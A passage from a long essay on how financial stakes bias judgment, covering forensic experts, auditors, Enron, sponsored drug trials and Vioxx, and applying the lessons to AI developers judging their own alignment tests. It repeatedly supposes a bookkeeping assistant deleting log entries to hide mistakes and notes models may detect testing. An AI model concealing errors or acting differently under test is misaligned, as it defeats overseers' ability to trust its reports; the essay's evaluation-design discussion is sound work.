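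The researchers tried to make the job look real. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they offered experts free training in two common tools for assessing offenders' risk if they came back a few weeks later to score files at $100 each. A retired lawyer then met each expert for 15 minutes and posed as counsel for one side. As prosecutor, he said that the offenders his office brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. As defence counsel, he said that not every sex offender poses a high risk. In both roles he hinted at future work, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013). Only four experts realised they were being deceived, and the researchers discarded their scores.

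One of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist, has a maximum score of 40 and requires judgments such as whether an offender is superficially charming. In each of the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offender about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. Some of the experts also scored a fourth offender, who showed so few signs of psychopathy that there was little room for lower scores. The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if neither were biased.

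The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a court might. In 29% of these pairings, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation would produce such a gap less than 3% of the time. Comparing those two figures probably overstates the employer's influence, because experts on the same side also disagreed far more than the tool's normal error would suggest. The prosecution experts' scores on one case ranged from about 12 to 35. If the scores on each side followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of four points, a three-point shift between the sides would put about 30% of pairings more than six points apart in the expected direction, close to the observed 29%. With no shift, the figure would still be about 14%. On these assumptions, working for a side roughly doubled the number of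 large gaps.

The other tool, the Static-99R, requires less judgment, and the bias was weaker. The difference between the sides was statistically significant in only one of the four cases. This is a reason for an AI developer to count things where possible. Two people are more likely to agree on whether the bookkeeping assistant deleted a log entry than on whether it meant to hide a mistake.

People can report even a precise score in a biased way. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 evaluators by Chevalier and colleagues. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour ways of reporting a score that convey the lowest possible risk, partly through their choice of comparison group of offenders. The survey cannot show whether the work shaped these habits or whether defence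 lawyers hire people who already have them.

The experts in the experiment had little idea that they had been swayed. Even after the researchers sent them their scores, they thought other people were the vulnerable ones. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and experienced evaluators suspected beginners. RSOL Wisconsin reports that the researchers looked for traits that predicted who was swayed and found none, and that the effect did not come from a few grossly biased people. So a developer cannot easily solve the problem by picking staff who seem resistant to bias.

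The experiment is also hard to repeat. Boccaccini joked to Pacific Standard that the participants would never believe the researchers again. But the same team had already found lopsided scores in real court cases in Texas. Lawyers in those cases might have hired experts who already agreed with them, but random assignment rules out that explanation in the experiment. The court records make it less likely that the experiment's result came from its artificial setting.

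### Recording a judgment before the stake is known

The lawsuit and commission experiments suggest that people should judge the evidence before they know which answer would benefit them. A developer's employees can't quite do this, because they know who employs them before they read any transcripts.

Writing down an opinion early may not be enough to prevent bias. Moore and colleagues had half of their auditors work out their own figures before seeing the client's accounts, and the other half afterwards. The order made no detectable difference, and auditors who worked for the company were still more lenient. All the auditors knew from the start who their client was. An experiment of that size could have missed a modest benefit, but the result suggests that judging before knowing which answer is welcome is a stronger safeguard than judging before seeing someone else's answer.

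A developer could hide which model produced each transcript from the people judging it. Suppose the new bookkeeping assistant deleted log entries in six runs, and a model already on sale did the same in six others. Someone outside the team removes the models' names and shuffles the 12 transcripts. Readers then mark each one as concealment, confusion or unclear, and the developer records their answers before anyone reveals which model produced which transcript. A reader who wants the new model to launch doesn't know which transcripts to excuse. Drug researchers use blinded assessors for much the same reason.

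Readers may still recognise a model by its style, or by a tool that only the new version has. They may also excuse both models equally if they want to believe that the company's products are generally safe. Adding transcripts from rivals' models, and from models that a researcher has deliberately trained to conceal their mistakes, would help expose this leniency. An executive could still overrule the readers, but would have to explain why the decision differs from the dated record of their judgments.

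### Disclosing the conflict

A simpler remedy is to leave the judgment with the interested party and disclose the interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), where participants guessed the value of a jar of coins. They saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, and relied on advisers who could examine it closely. Some advisers were paid more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers who gained from high guesses gave inflated advice, and they inflated it further when participants knew about their incentive. Those participants discounted the advice, but not enough, and their guesses were less accurate than those of participants who didn't know about the incentive.

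Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may feel free to exaggerate because they have given a warning, or they may exaggerate to offset how much they expect people to discount their advice. Cain's later doctoral dissertation examines disclosure's shortcomings and which organisations are likely to suffer most from them. Sah and Loewenstein later found a benefit of disclosure in *Nothing to Declare* (2014). Advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so when they would otherwise have to disclose it.

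Readers already know that an AI developer profits from its models, so saying so in a system card would tell them little. They also could not work out how much to discount the developer's judgment, since even the agents in Moore's experiments could not estimate their own bias. It would be more useful to disclose who made the ruling, how many shares they held, and whether they had worked on the model. A developer that expected to publish this might choose someone with less at stake.

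### From a $3 bonus to a launch decision

Participants in these experiments stood to gain a few dollars, or at most some further consulting work. Autor's reasons to doubt that the lawsuit results apply to real disputes include the low stakes, the participants' inexperience, and the risk that they did what they thought the researchers wanted. Inexperience cannot explain the results for the auditors or the forensic experts. The effect of low stakes is harder to assess, because a larger stake can increase bias but also give people more reason to be accurate. An employee with $40 million in shares has far more reason to want a launch than an agent with a $3 bonus has to please a client, but that employee could also lose a fortune and a career if the release were disastrous.

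Researchers disagree about which influence is stronger. Murrie and colleagues argue that their experiment understated the problem, since real experts may deal with a lawyer for weeks or months and can choose whom to interview. Moore and colleagues say perhaps the most serious weakness of their own work is that no participant faced punishment for fraud. They doubt that penalties cancel out the temptations in real professions, but their experiments didn't test this. A field experiment with auditors in Gujarat, India, provides better evidence about people whose livelihoods depend on the work.

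The participants also worked largely alone and made their judgments in a single session. An alignment team argues over a finding for days. In that time a sceptical colleague may catch a weak excuse, or a group that shares the same hopes may make the excuse more convincing. Unlike the participants, the team also has earlier judgments to defend.

Giving everyone the same file also leaves out how the file is made. In an experiment that Autor describes, Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) had participants question suspects about a staged theft. They told some questioners that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that only 20% were. This expectation strongly affected whom the questioners thought guilty, and it may have affected the interviews too. Observers who listened to recordings judged 40% of suspects guilty when the questioner had expected guilt and 30% when the questioner had expected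 innocence, although chance could explain that gap (p < 0.08). The questioners had an expectation but no financial interest. A team that hopes for a harmless result could shape its tests in a similar way. If it rarely gives the bookkeeping assistant a mistake worth hiding, even a blinded reader will find little concealment in the transcripts.

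## Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

The company that sells a drug usually pays for its trials, and often designs and runs them. The company therefore helps produce the evidence it later interprets, unlike the participants in the laboratory experiments, who all received a finished file. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that industry funds 70% of clinical trials and that an average late-stage trial costs $35 million. Governments, universities and rival companies pay for other trials, so researchers can check whether the results depend on who paid.

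### Sponsored and independent studies

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Only four papers covered side effects, and their results were too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

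The sponsored studies looked no worse on the standard checks of trial quality. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, how they concealed upcoming assignments, how many patients they lost track of, or how selectively they reported outcomes. Sponsored studies more often reported satisfactory blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who received which treatment. A reviewer using a standard checklist would probably have missed whatever produced the favourable results.

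But the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies. A reader who skipped to the conclusion would therefore have been misled more often, even if the numbers earlier in the article were accurate. This finding comes from only six papers. Lundh and colleagues rate the quality of their evidence as low for favourable conclusions and moderate for favourable results.

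### The same drugs under different sponsors

Companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work. A company that drops its weak candidates early will report better results than a university, even if both are completely fair. A company may also compare its drug with a weak competitor. Oostrom finds that companies do both, so the Cochrane figures cannot show how much a sponsor's interest changes the result for a given drug.

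Oostrom compared trials that tested the same drugs but had different funders. Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993, and over the next decade and a half it paid for trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. All 17 trials were double-blind, so neither the patients nor the people treating them were supposed to know who was taking which drug.

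Oostrom then extended the comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, several trials compared the antidepressant paroxetine with a placebo. In trials involving its manufacturer, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded to treatment, compared with 31% on the placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The difference between the gaps, 14 points, is the estimated effect of sponsorship for paroxetine versus placebo. Subtracting the placebo group's response removes the effect of anything that raises or lowers the response of everyone in a trial, such as milder illness.

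Across all the drugs, the manufacturer's involvement raised a drug's reported advantage by 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.07 to 0.27), about half the average advantage of 0.35. Sponsorship also raised a drug's chance of being the most effective in its trial by 28 percentage points, when the average for all treatments was 39%. The effect on reported advantage was larger, at 0.25 standard deviations, for pairs of drugs that only industry had tested. That makes sense if rival companies were each favouring their own drug.

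The size of the effect depends on how Oostrom measures it. Her definition of sponsorship includes trials in which an author merely declared a financial tie to the manufacturer, and leaving these out lowers the estimate to 0.15. Companies also tend to test drugs early, when a drug may have had a run of lucky results, and adjusting for the time since approval lowers it to 0.14. It falls to 0.10 if larger trials count for more. For antipsychotics alone it is 0.09, which could be due to chance.

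In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues looked only at trials that compared newer antipsychotics with each other. They removed the drugs' names and doses from the abstracts of 30 industry-funded reports, and two physicians who didn't know the sponsors rated which drug each abstract favoured. The physicians rated 27 of the 30 as favouring the sponsor's drug. Some trials of the same two drugs, sponsored by different companies, reached opposite conclusions.

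This pattern is far more lopsided than Oostrom's small estimate for antipsychotics would suggest. One likely reason is that Oostrom used a standard measure of symptoms, whereas the physicians rated the overall message of an abstract, which can also reflect side effects, secondary measures and wording. If so, much of the bias in these trials lay in what the companies chose to emphasise. Heres and colleagues did not have the few independent reports rated in the same way, so we can't tell from their study how often a drug is favoured when its maker isn't paying for the trial.

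### Doses, patients and comparison drugs

A company can favour its own drug by giving the rival drug at the wrong dose. Heres and colleagues found trials that allowed up to 12 mg a day of risperidone, although studies from the mid-1990s had put the best range at 4 to 8 mg and found that higher doses caused more side effects without extra benefit. Some trials sponsored by risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, which ruled out the 20 mg dose that Heres and colleagues considered most effective.

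The choice of patients can also favor the sponsor's drug. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs were tested against it, and the published reports seldom stated whether the trials had excluded people whom risperidone had already failed to help. Enrolling many such patients would make almost any alternative look good. In other trials, the sponsor set such a loose standard for calling two drugs equivalent that a new drug could meet it with just over 60% of the comparison drug's effect.

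Each of these choices has a plausible defence. Doctors were still debating the right dose of risperidone, and the earliest trials began before the better evidence was available. Heres and colleagues call most of the problems they found subtle and concede that they cannot prove any of them changed a result. The two authors who looked for the problems also knew who had sponsored each trial, so their expectations may have influenced what they found.

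Oostrom tested some of these explanations. Sponsored and other trials of the same pair of drugs had similar doses, lengths and numbers of patients, and adjusting for such features barely changed the estimated effect of sponsorship. She estimates that the features she could measure account for 4% of that effect, but the estimate is uncertain and the share could be as high as 45%. She had no data on how closely staff monitored patients or how willing patients were to take their pills.

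### Trials that disappear or change their results

Most of the effect that Oostrom found seems to arise after a trial ends. Records at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can be used to check this, because a company seeking approval for a drug has to give the agency the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records on 12 antidepressants with articles in medical journals.

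The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials that the FDA judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that Turner's team thought conveyed a positive result, and 3 were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive. The journal articles also overstated how well the drugs worked by 32% overall.

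Turner's team could not tell whether the companies had withheld bad results or the journals had rejected them. Oostrom's data suggest that the companies withheld them. An extra standard deviation of effectiveness raised the chance of publication by about 15 percentage points for sponsored drugs but made no clear difference for unsponsored ones. If journals were simply rejecting dull results, they should have treated both alike.

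Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, followed up with a study of 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the other 15, 7 (47%) were published accurately, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the researchers' updated count. Journals exaggerated the newer drugs' efficacy by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs, and the exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs.

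Two of the trials that the newer articles misrepresented show how a company can change a result without altering any data. Both compared the antidepressant desvenlafaxine with a placebo, and neither found a significant difference under the analysis the company had planned. The published article combined the two trials and used a different method of handling patients who dropped out, which produced a significant result. Turner and colleagues calculated that the combined result would not have been significant without the change of method. The article did report the two nonsignificant results, but only on the fifth page of its results section.

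To estimate how much of the sponsorship effect comes from missing trials, Oostrom added the 77 unpublished trials she could find, which reduced the effect by 20%. Many others must exist, since her data included results for only 23% of a set of relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones she found, including them all would remove about 90% of the effect. She calls this estimate a back-of-the-envelope exercise, and it depends heavily on that assumption.

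### Registering a trial before it starts

In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to require preregistration, meaning that researchers must enter a trial in a public register before they enrol any patients. The entry usually names the outcome that the trial will measure. Outsiders can then see if the results never appear or if the article reports a different outcome, so registration can expose a team that reports only its most favourable analysis.

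In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect fell from 0.22 standard deviations before 2005 to about 0.07 afterwards, a statistically significant drop. The effect was close to zero among preregistered trials and 0.19 among the rest. The difference between preregistered and other trials is significant only at the 10% level, partly because just 12% of the treatments in her data came from preregistered trials.

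Preregistration may not explain all of the improvement. A 2007 US law required companies to report the results of many trials, and lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants made hiding results riskier. Oostrom's estimates kept falling after that law passed. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part, but accept that reporting might have improved substantially without them.

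Compliance is still poor. Turner and colleagues report that the US government had left uncollected more than $5 billion in fines for late or missing results, and that journals continued to publish many trials that researchers had registered late or not at all. They favour Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and makes a preliminary decision on publishing it before there are any results. More than 300 journals offered this, but few of the major medical journals did.

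### Who reads an ambiguous outcome

Missing trials mislead the public, but the company knows about them. To find out whether people who run a trial also mislead themselves, researchers need two assessments of the same patients, one by someone who knows which treatment each patient received and one by someone who doesn't. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) found 21 trials that had collected both, with 4,391 patients in all. Most of the trials required a yes-or-no judgment on something open to interpretation, such as whether a wound had healed.

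On average, assessors who knew which treatment patients had received exaggerated the benefit, as measured by the odds ratio, by 36%. Suppose a blinded assessor finds that treatment failed for 40% of patients on the new therapy and 50% of those on the old one. An unblinded assessor with the average bias who agreed on the 50% figure would put failures on the new therapy at about 30%, which would double the apparent benefit from 10 percentage points to 20. The true average exaggeration could be much smaller or larger, since the confidence interval runs from 4% to 57%.

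Very few changed judgments produced this bias. The two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of patients in the typical trial, and most of their disagreements cancelled out. Reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. In the bookkeeping test, 3% of the 50 runs is one or two transcripts. A developer could therefore find high agreement between its team's readings and an outsider's and still have a serious bias in its result.

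Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues repeated the study in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013), using 16 trials that measured outcomes on rating scales, such as scales for the severity of an illness. Assessors who knew which treatment patients had received exaggerated the effect by 68%, but the plausible range was again very wide, from 14% to 230%.

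These studies do not show that money caused the bias. In the 2012 study, assessors who were more involved in a trial were not clearly more biased. Someone with no stake can still expect a new treatment to work. Also, most of the trials were of surgery or other procedures, where blinding is difficult. Blinding the assessors guards against the bias whatever its cause.

Other reviews find a smaller effect. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined 47 studies and concluded that unblinded assessors probably overstate benefits, but only modestly. Most of those studies compared different trials, so other differences between the trials could have hidden or exaggerated the effect. The effect also depends on what assessors are judging, because knowing the treatment gives them little scope to misjudge an objective outcome such as death. *Empirical Evidence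 of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a negligible effect in studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes.

Large trials often add another safeguard, a central committee of specialists that decides whether each reported event, such as a suspected stroke, really happened. *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, 2016) compared the committees' decisions with those of local staff in 47 trials with 275,078 patients. On average, the committees made no difference to the estimated effect of treatment (the ratio between the two sets of estimates was 1.00, with a confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.04).

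This is a precise null result, but it comes mostly from trials that had less need of a committee, because the local staff in 35 of the 47 were already blinded. In ten trials, unblinded local staff chose which events to send to the committee, and the committee's estimates were no less favourable to the new treatment than the staff's. In the other two, the committee's cases came from a source independent of the unblinded staff. The staff's estimates in those trials were about 24% more favourable than the committee's, but with only two trials this could easily be chance.

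A committee cannot correct a decision it never sees. If a nurse knows a patient is taking the new drug and attributes the patient's chest pain to indigestion, no specialist will review it as a possible heart attack. An AI developer would have the same problem if it asked outsiders to judge only the transcripts its team had found suspicious. The outsiders would need to draw their own sample from all the runs, including those the team had judged harmless.

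### Vioxx and the missing placebo

Rofecoxib, which Merck began selling as Vioxx in 1999, was a painkiller meant to be easier on the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen. To show this, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took one drug or the other for a median of nine months. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. People on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as people on naproxen, but a full count showed they had 20 heart attacks compared with 4.

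These figures could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. The trial could not distinguish the two because nobody in it took a placebo. Merck argued that naproxen was protective, which was plausible because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. This explanation also suited the company, whose sales of Vioxx would reach about $2.5 billion a year.

For Merck's explanation to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, whereas aspirin prevents about a quarter to a third. If naproxen prevented 30% and Vioxx had no effect, the 24 heart attacks should have split into about 14 on Vioxx and 10 on naproxen, and a split as lopsided as 20 to 4 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Merck could have been right that naproxen protected the heart and still have had good reason to worry about Vioxx.

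VIGOR had a data monitoring board, a committee that reviews the results for each treatment group during a trial and can recommend stopping it. By late 1999 the board had noticed more heart and circulation problems in one group. It let the trial continue and asked for a separate analysis of those problems. Continuing was not obviously wrong, because the board had no placebo group for comparison. But the board's job was to oversee the trial, and once the trial ended, Merck was free to promote its own interpretation of the results.

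The published article listed 17 of the 20 heart attacks on Vioxx. Merck had stopped counting heart problems about a month before it stopped counting stomach problems, and the other three heart attacks happened in between. In December 2005, the journal's editors published an expression of concern about the omission. The authors replied that they had kept to a cut-off date set in advance. Setting the date in advance normally protects against selective counting, but an earlier cut-off for harms than for benefits favours the drug even if everyone keeps to it.

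The FDA had the full count and added the heart findings to Vioxx's label in April 2002, but the drug stayed on sale. Further comparisons with naproxen could not have settled the question. Oostrom mentions one such Merck trial, which the company's chief scientist grouped with "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

The answer came from a trial Merck had started to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. About 2,600 people took either Vioxx, at half the dose used in VIGOR, or a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events affected 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo, nearly twice the rate. Nobody in the comparison group was assigned naproxen, so a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the difference. The monitoring board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004, almost four years after it published VIGOR.

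Merck's scientists may have sincerely believed their explanation, which would also have made testing it seem less urgent. Either way, Merck was wrong to keep selling the drug on the strength of a harmless explanation that nobody had tested. An AI developer that attributes deleted log entries to a confusing instruction is in a similar position, but it can reword the instruction and rerun the test within days, at little cost and without putting patients at risk.

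### From drug trials to model tests

The FDA receives the plan for a trial before the trial starts, which is how Turner's team could identify the 22 trials that never appeared in journals. AI developers have no comparable duty to tell an agency about every alignment test before they run it. An outsider can check the tests a system card describes but has no complete list to compare them with. To repeat Turner's study on system cards, researchers would need developers to keep such a list and let someone else see it.

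Drug trials also measure outcomes in unusually settled ways. For decades, the standard measure for antidepressants has been the share of patients whose score on a depression scale falls by at least half in about eight weeks. Alignment tests are much newer, a developer may write a fresh set for each model, and the model may detect that it is being tested. The developer therefore has more freedom to choose what to measure and more ways to explain a bad result. The sponsorship effect arose in a field with a regulator, fixed measures and double-blind trials, so there is no reason to assume it is smaller in a less regulated field.

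The 49% figure does not carry over to AI developers. Most of it probably reflects what drug companies told doctors, and the companies knew the unpublished results. It is therefore better evidence about what a developer might leave out of a system card than about how its executives privately read a transcript. The studies of blinded assessors are closer to that private reading, and they suggest a real but uncertain bias that depends on a small number of borderline judgments.

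Rival AI developers also correct each other less than rival drug companies do. A drug company can buy a competitor's approved drug and run its own trial, as Wyeth did with Prozac, and doctors then see two biased answers instead of one. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, but before release they can usually examine it only with the developer's permission. Even after release, they rarely have access to its internal computations.

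Preregistration would be easier for an AI developer than for a drug company, because the developer could file the plan for a test in minutes. The plan would state the number of runs, what counts as a violation, which runs the team may exclude, and what result would lead the developer to delay the model. The plan could not cover surprises, and some of the most important findings about a model turn up when researchers are looking for something else. After a surprise finding, the developer could still register the follow-up test before running it and state what result would make it reject a harmless explanation of the finding.

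## Auditors before and after Enron, and what changes when the payer changes

An outside assessor has no product to launch, but it still has an incentive to please the company it examines if that company chooses and pays it. Auditors have long worked under this arrangement. US companies with publicly traded shares must have an outside accounting firm audit their financial statements, and they pay the firm themselves. After the Enron scandal, Congress put new limits on the relationship between auditors and their clients, but the clients still pay. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat later tested an arrangement in which the client neither chose nor paid the auditor, and measured the effects.

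### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting, according to the US Senate report *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002).

Some of Andersen's consulting helped design deals that it then had to audit. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships that traded with Enron, and Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on these and a related partnership. It also advised on the Raptors, a set of deals that were meant to protect Enron against losses on its investments but depended on the value of Enron's own shares. Andersen later concluded that the accounting method it had recommended for the Raptors broke the rules, and the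 correction cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. An auditor who objected earlier would have been criticising colleagues' work that the client had already paid for.

Enron's directors thought the overlap was an advantage. The board's audit committee, which dealt with the auditor, reviewed Andersen's independence every year but rarely spoke to Andersen outside official meetings. At a hearing, a senator asked the committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management. Jaedicke said no, and added that auditors who did so "would not last very long."

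Fox News (2015) reports that in February 2001 Andersen's staff discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest, estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and concluded that they could manage the risks. Andersen also overruled its own accounting specialists, one of whom lost his role on the account at Enron's request.

Much of the later criticism was about Andersen's consulting work for Enron. But even without that work, Andersen would have had a $25 million audit fee to lose, because Enron could dismiss its auditor.

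### The rules of 2002

Before Enron's collapse, government agencies and the profession's own organisations both regulated auditors, and the Congressional Research Service (2002) noted doubts about whether this was adequate. In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made five main changes to protect auditors' independence.

- **Banned services.** An audit firm may not sell an audit client bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing, the design of financial information systems or several other services. It may still sell tax advice if the audit committee approves.
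- **Appointment.** The audit committee, and not the managers, hires the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work. Committee members may not take consulting fees from the company.
- **Partner rotation.** The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both hand over after five years.
- **Cooling-off.** A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year.
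- **Inspection.** A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects audit firms and can punish them. It visits firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

The PCAOB is a private corporation funded by fees on listed companies, brokers and accounting firms, with no money from Congress (*Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB*, 2025). Listed companies therefore pay for the inspector through a common fund and cannot choose it, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. Congress also did not require companies to rotate whole audit firms, a measure that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, had supported, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) note in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting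 Firms*, their report on the Gujarat experiment.

The board has recently been under threat. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a tax and spending bill that would have transferred the board's work to the SEC, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. The provision was dropped only because a Senate official ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the board's chair resigned in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's chair. The SEC then cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, according to Ho (2026), in *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*.

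In November 2026 the PCAOB approved a five-year plan and a smaller 2027 budget of $350 million, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). It is overhauling its inspections and has set up five specialist enforcement units (Prickett 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). But in August it planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

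### What each rule achieved

Research on auditors' consulting fees increased after US companies began publishing them in 2001. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditor more for services other than auditing were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. These companies also had larger discretionary accruals, meaning that more of their reported profit depended on managers' estimates, such as how many customers would fail to pay. Both can be signs that managers adjusted the figures and the auditor let them.

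In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied a more drastic decision, whether to issue a going-concern opinion. An auditor must issue this public warning when it has substantial doubt that a company will survive the next year. Among companies in financial distress, auditors who earned more from non-audit services were no less likely to issue the warning. DeFond and colleagues suggest that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than losing the fees.

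These two findings are compatible. Kunda's work on motivated reasoning suggests that a stake in the outcome affects how people treat moderate evidence more than how they treat overwhelming evidence, and an estimate of unpaid bills is easier to dispute than evidence that a company is running out of cash. But the link with accruals may not be real. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, found that the link depended on how researchers adjusted for a company's performance, and they found no link between fees and whether companies met forecasts.

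*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts. It found no significant link between corrections and fees for internal auditing or for designing financial systems, two of the services that Congress banned. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business by giving it. Companies that paid their auditor more for miscellaneous other services had more corrections. But corrections reveal only the errors that someone found, and none of these studies assigned fees at random. A company that buys a lot of consulting may be merging or growing fast, which also makes its accounts harder to get right. The evidence for banning the services is therefore weak, though the studies don't show that the services were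 harmless.

There is some evidence from before the Act that independent audit committees help. Klein (2002), in *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*, found smaller abnormal accruals at companies with more independent committees. But companies chose their own committees, and well-run companies may have been more likely to choose independent ones. Enron also had an audit committee, which asked Andersen about its independence each year and accepted the answer.

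The best evidence on partner rotation is in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021), which used the board's own data. The paper found no sign that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that bringing in a new partner improved them. The new partner works for the same firm, which the same client still pays, and inherits the firm's earlier judgments. An AI developer would probably see a similarly small benefit if it replaced only the employee who reads the transcripts.

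Studies of people who move from an audit firm to its client have had mixed results. In *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals*, Menon and Williams (2004) found larger abnormal accruals at companies with a former partner of their audit firm among their officers or directors. In *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality*, Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005) found little evidence of lower-quality accounts. Neither study shows whether a one-year wait before such a move is long enough.

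Inspection has the strongest support. For years, China and several European countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms on their territory, even when those firms audited companies listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared these firms with foreign firms that the PCAOB could inspect. The firms open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions and reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways.

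DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, followed the same audit firms over time. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm later judged more of its clients' controls ineffective. These included clients whose accounts contained errors, which suggests that the firms were not just failing clients indiscriminately. Fees also rose. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that these were generally worse than the firms that stayed.

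Sarbanes-Oxley did not change who pays auditors, so studies of its effects cannot show what would happen if someone else paid. Credit ratings give some indication, because some agencies charge the company whose debt they rate and others charge investors. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by one agency of each kind. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

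### The experiment in Gujarat

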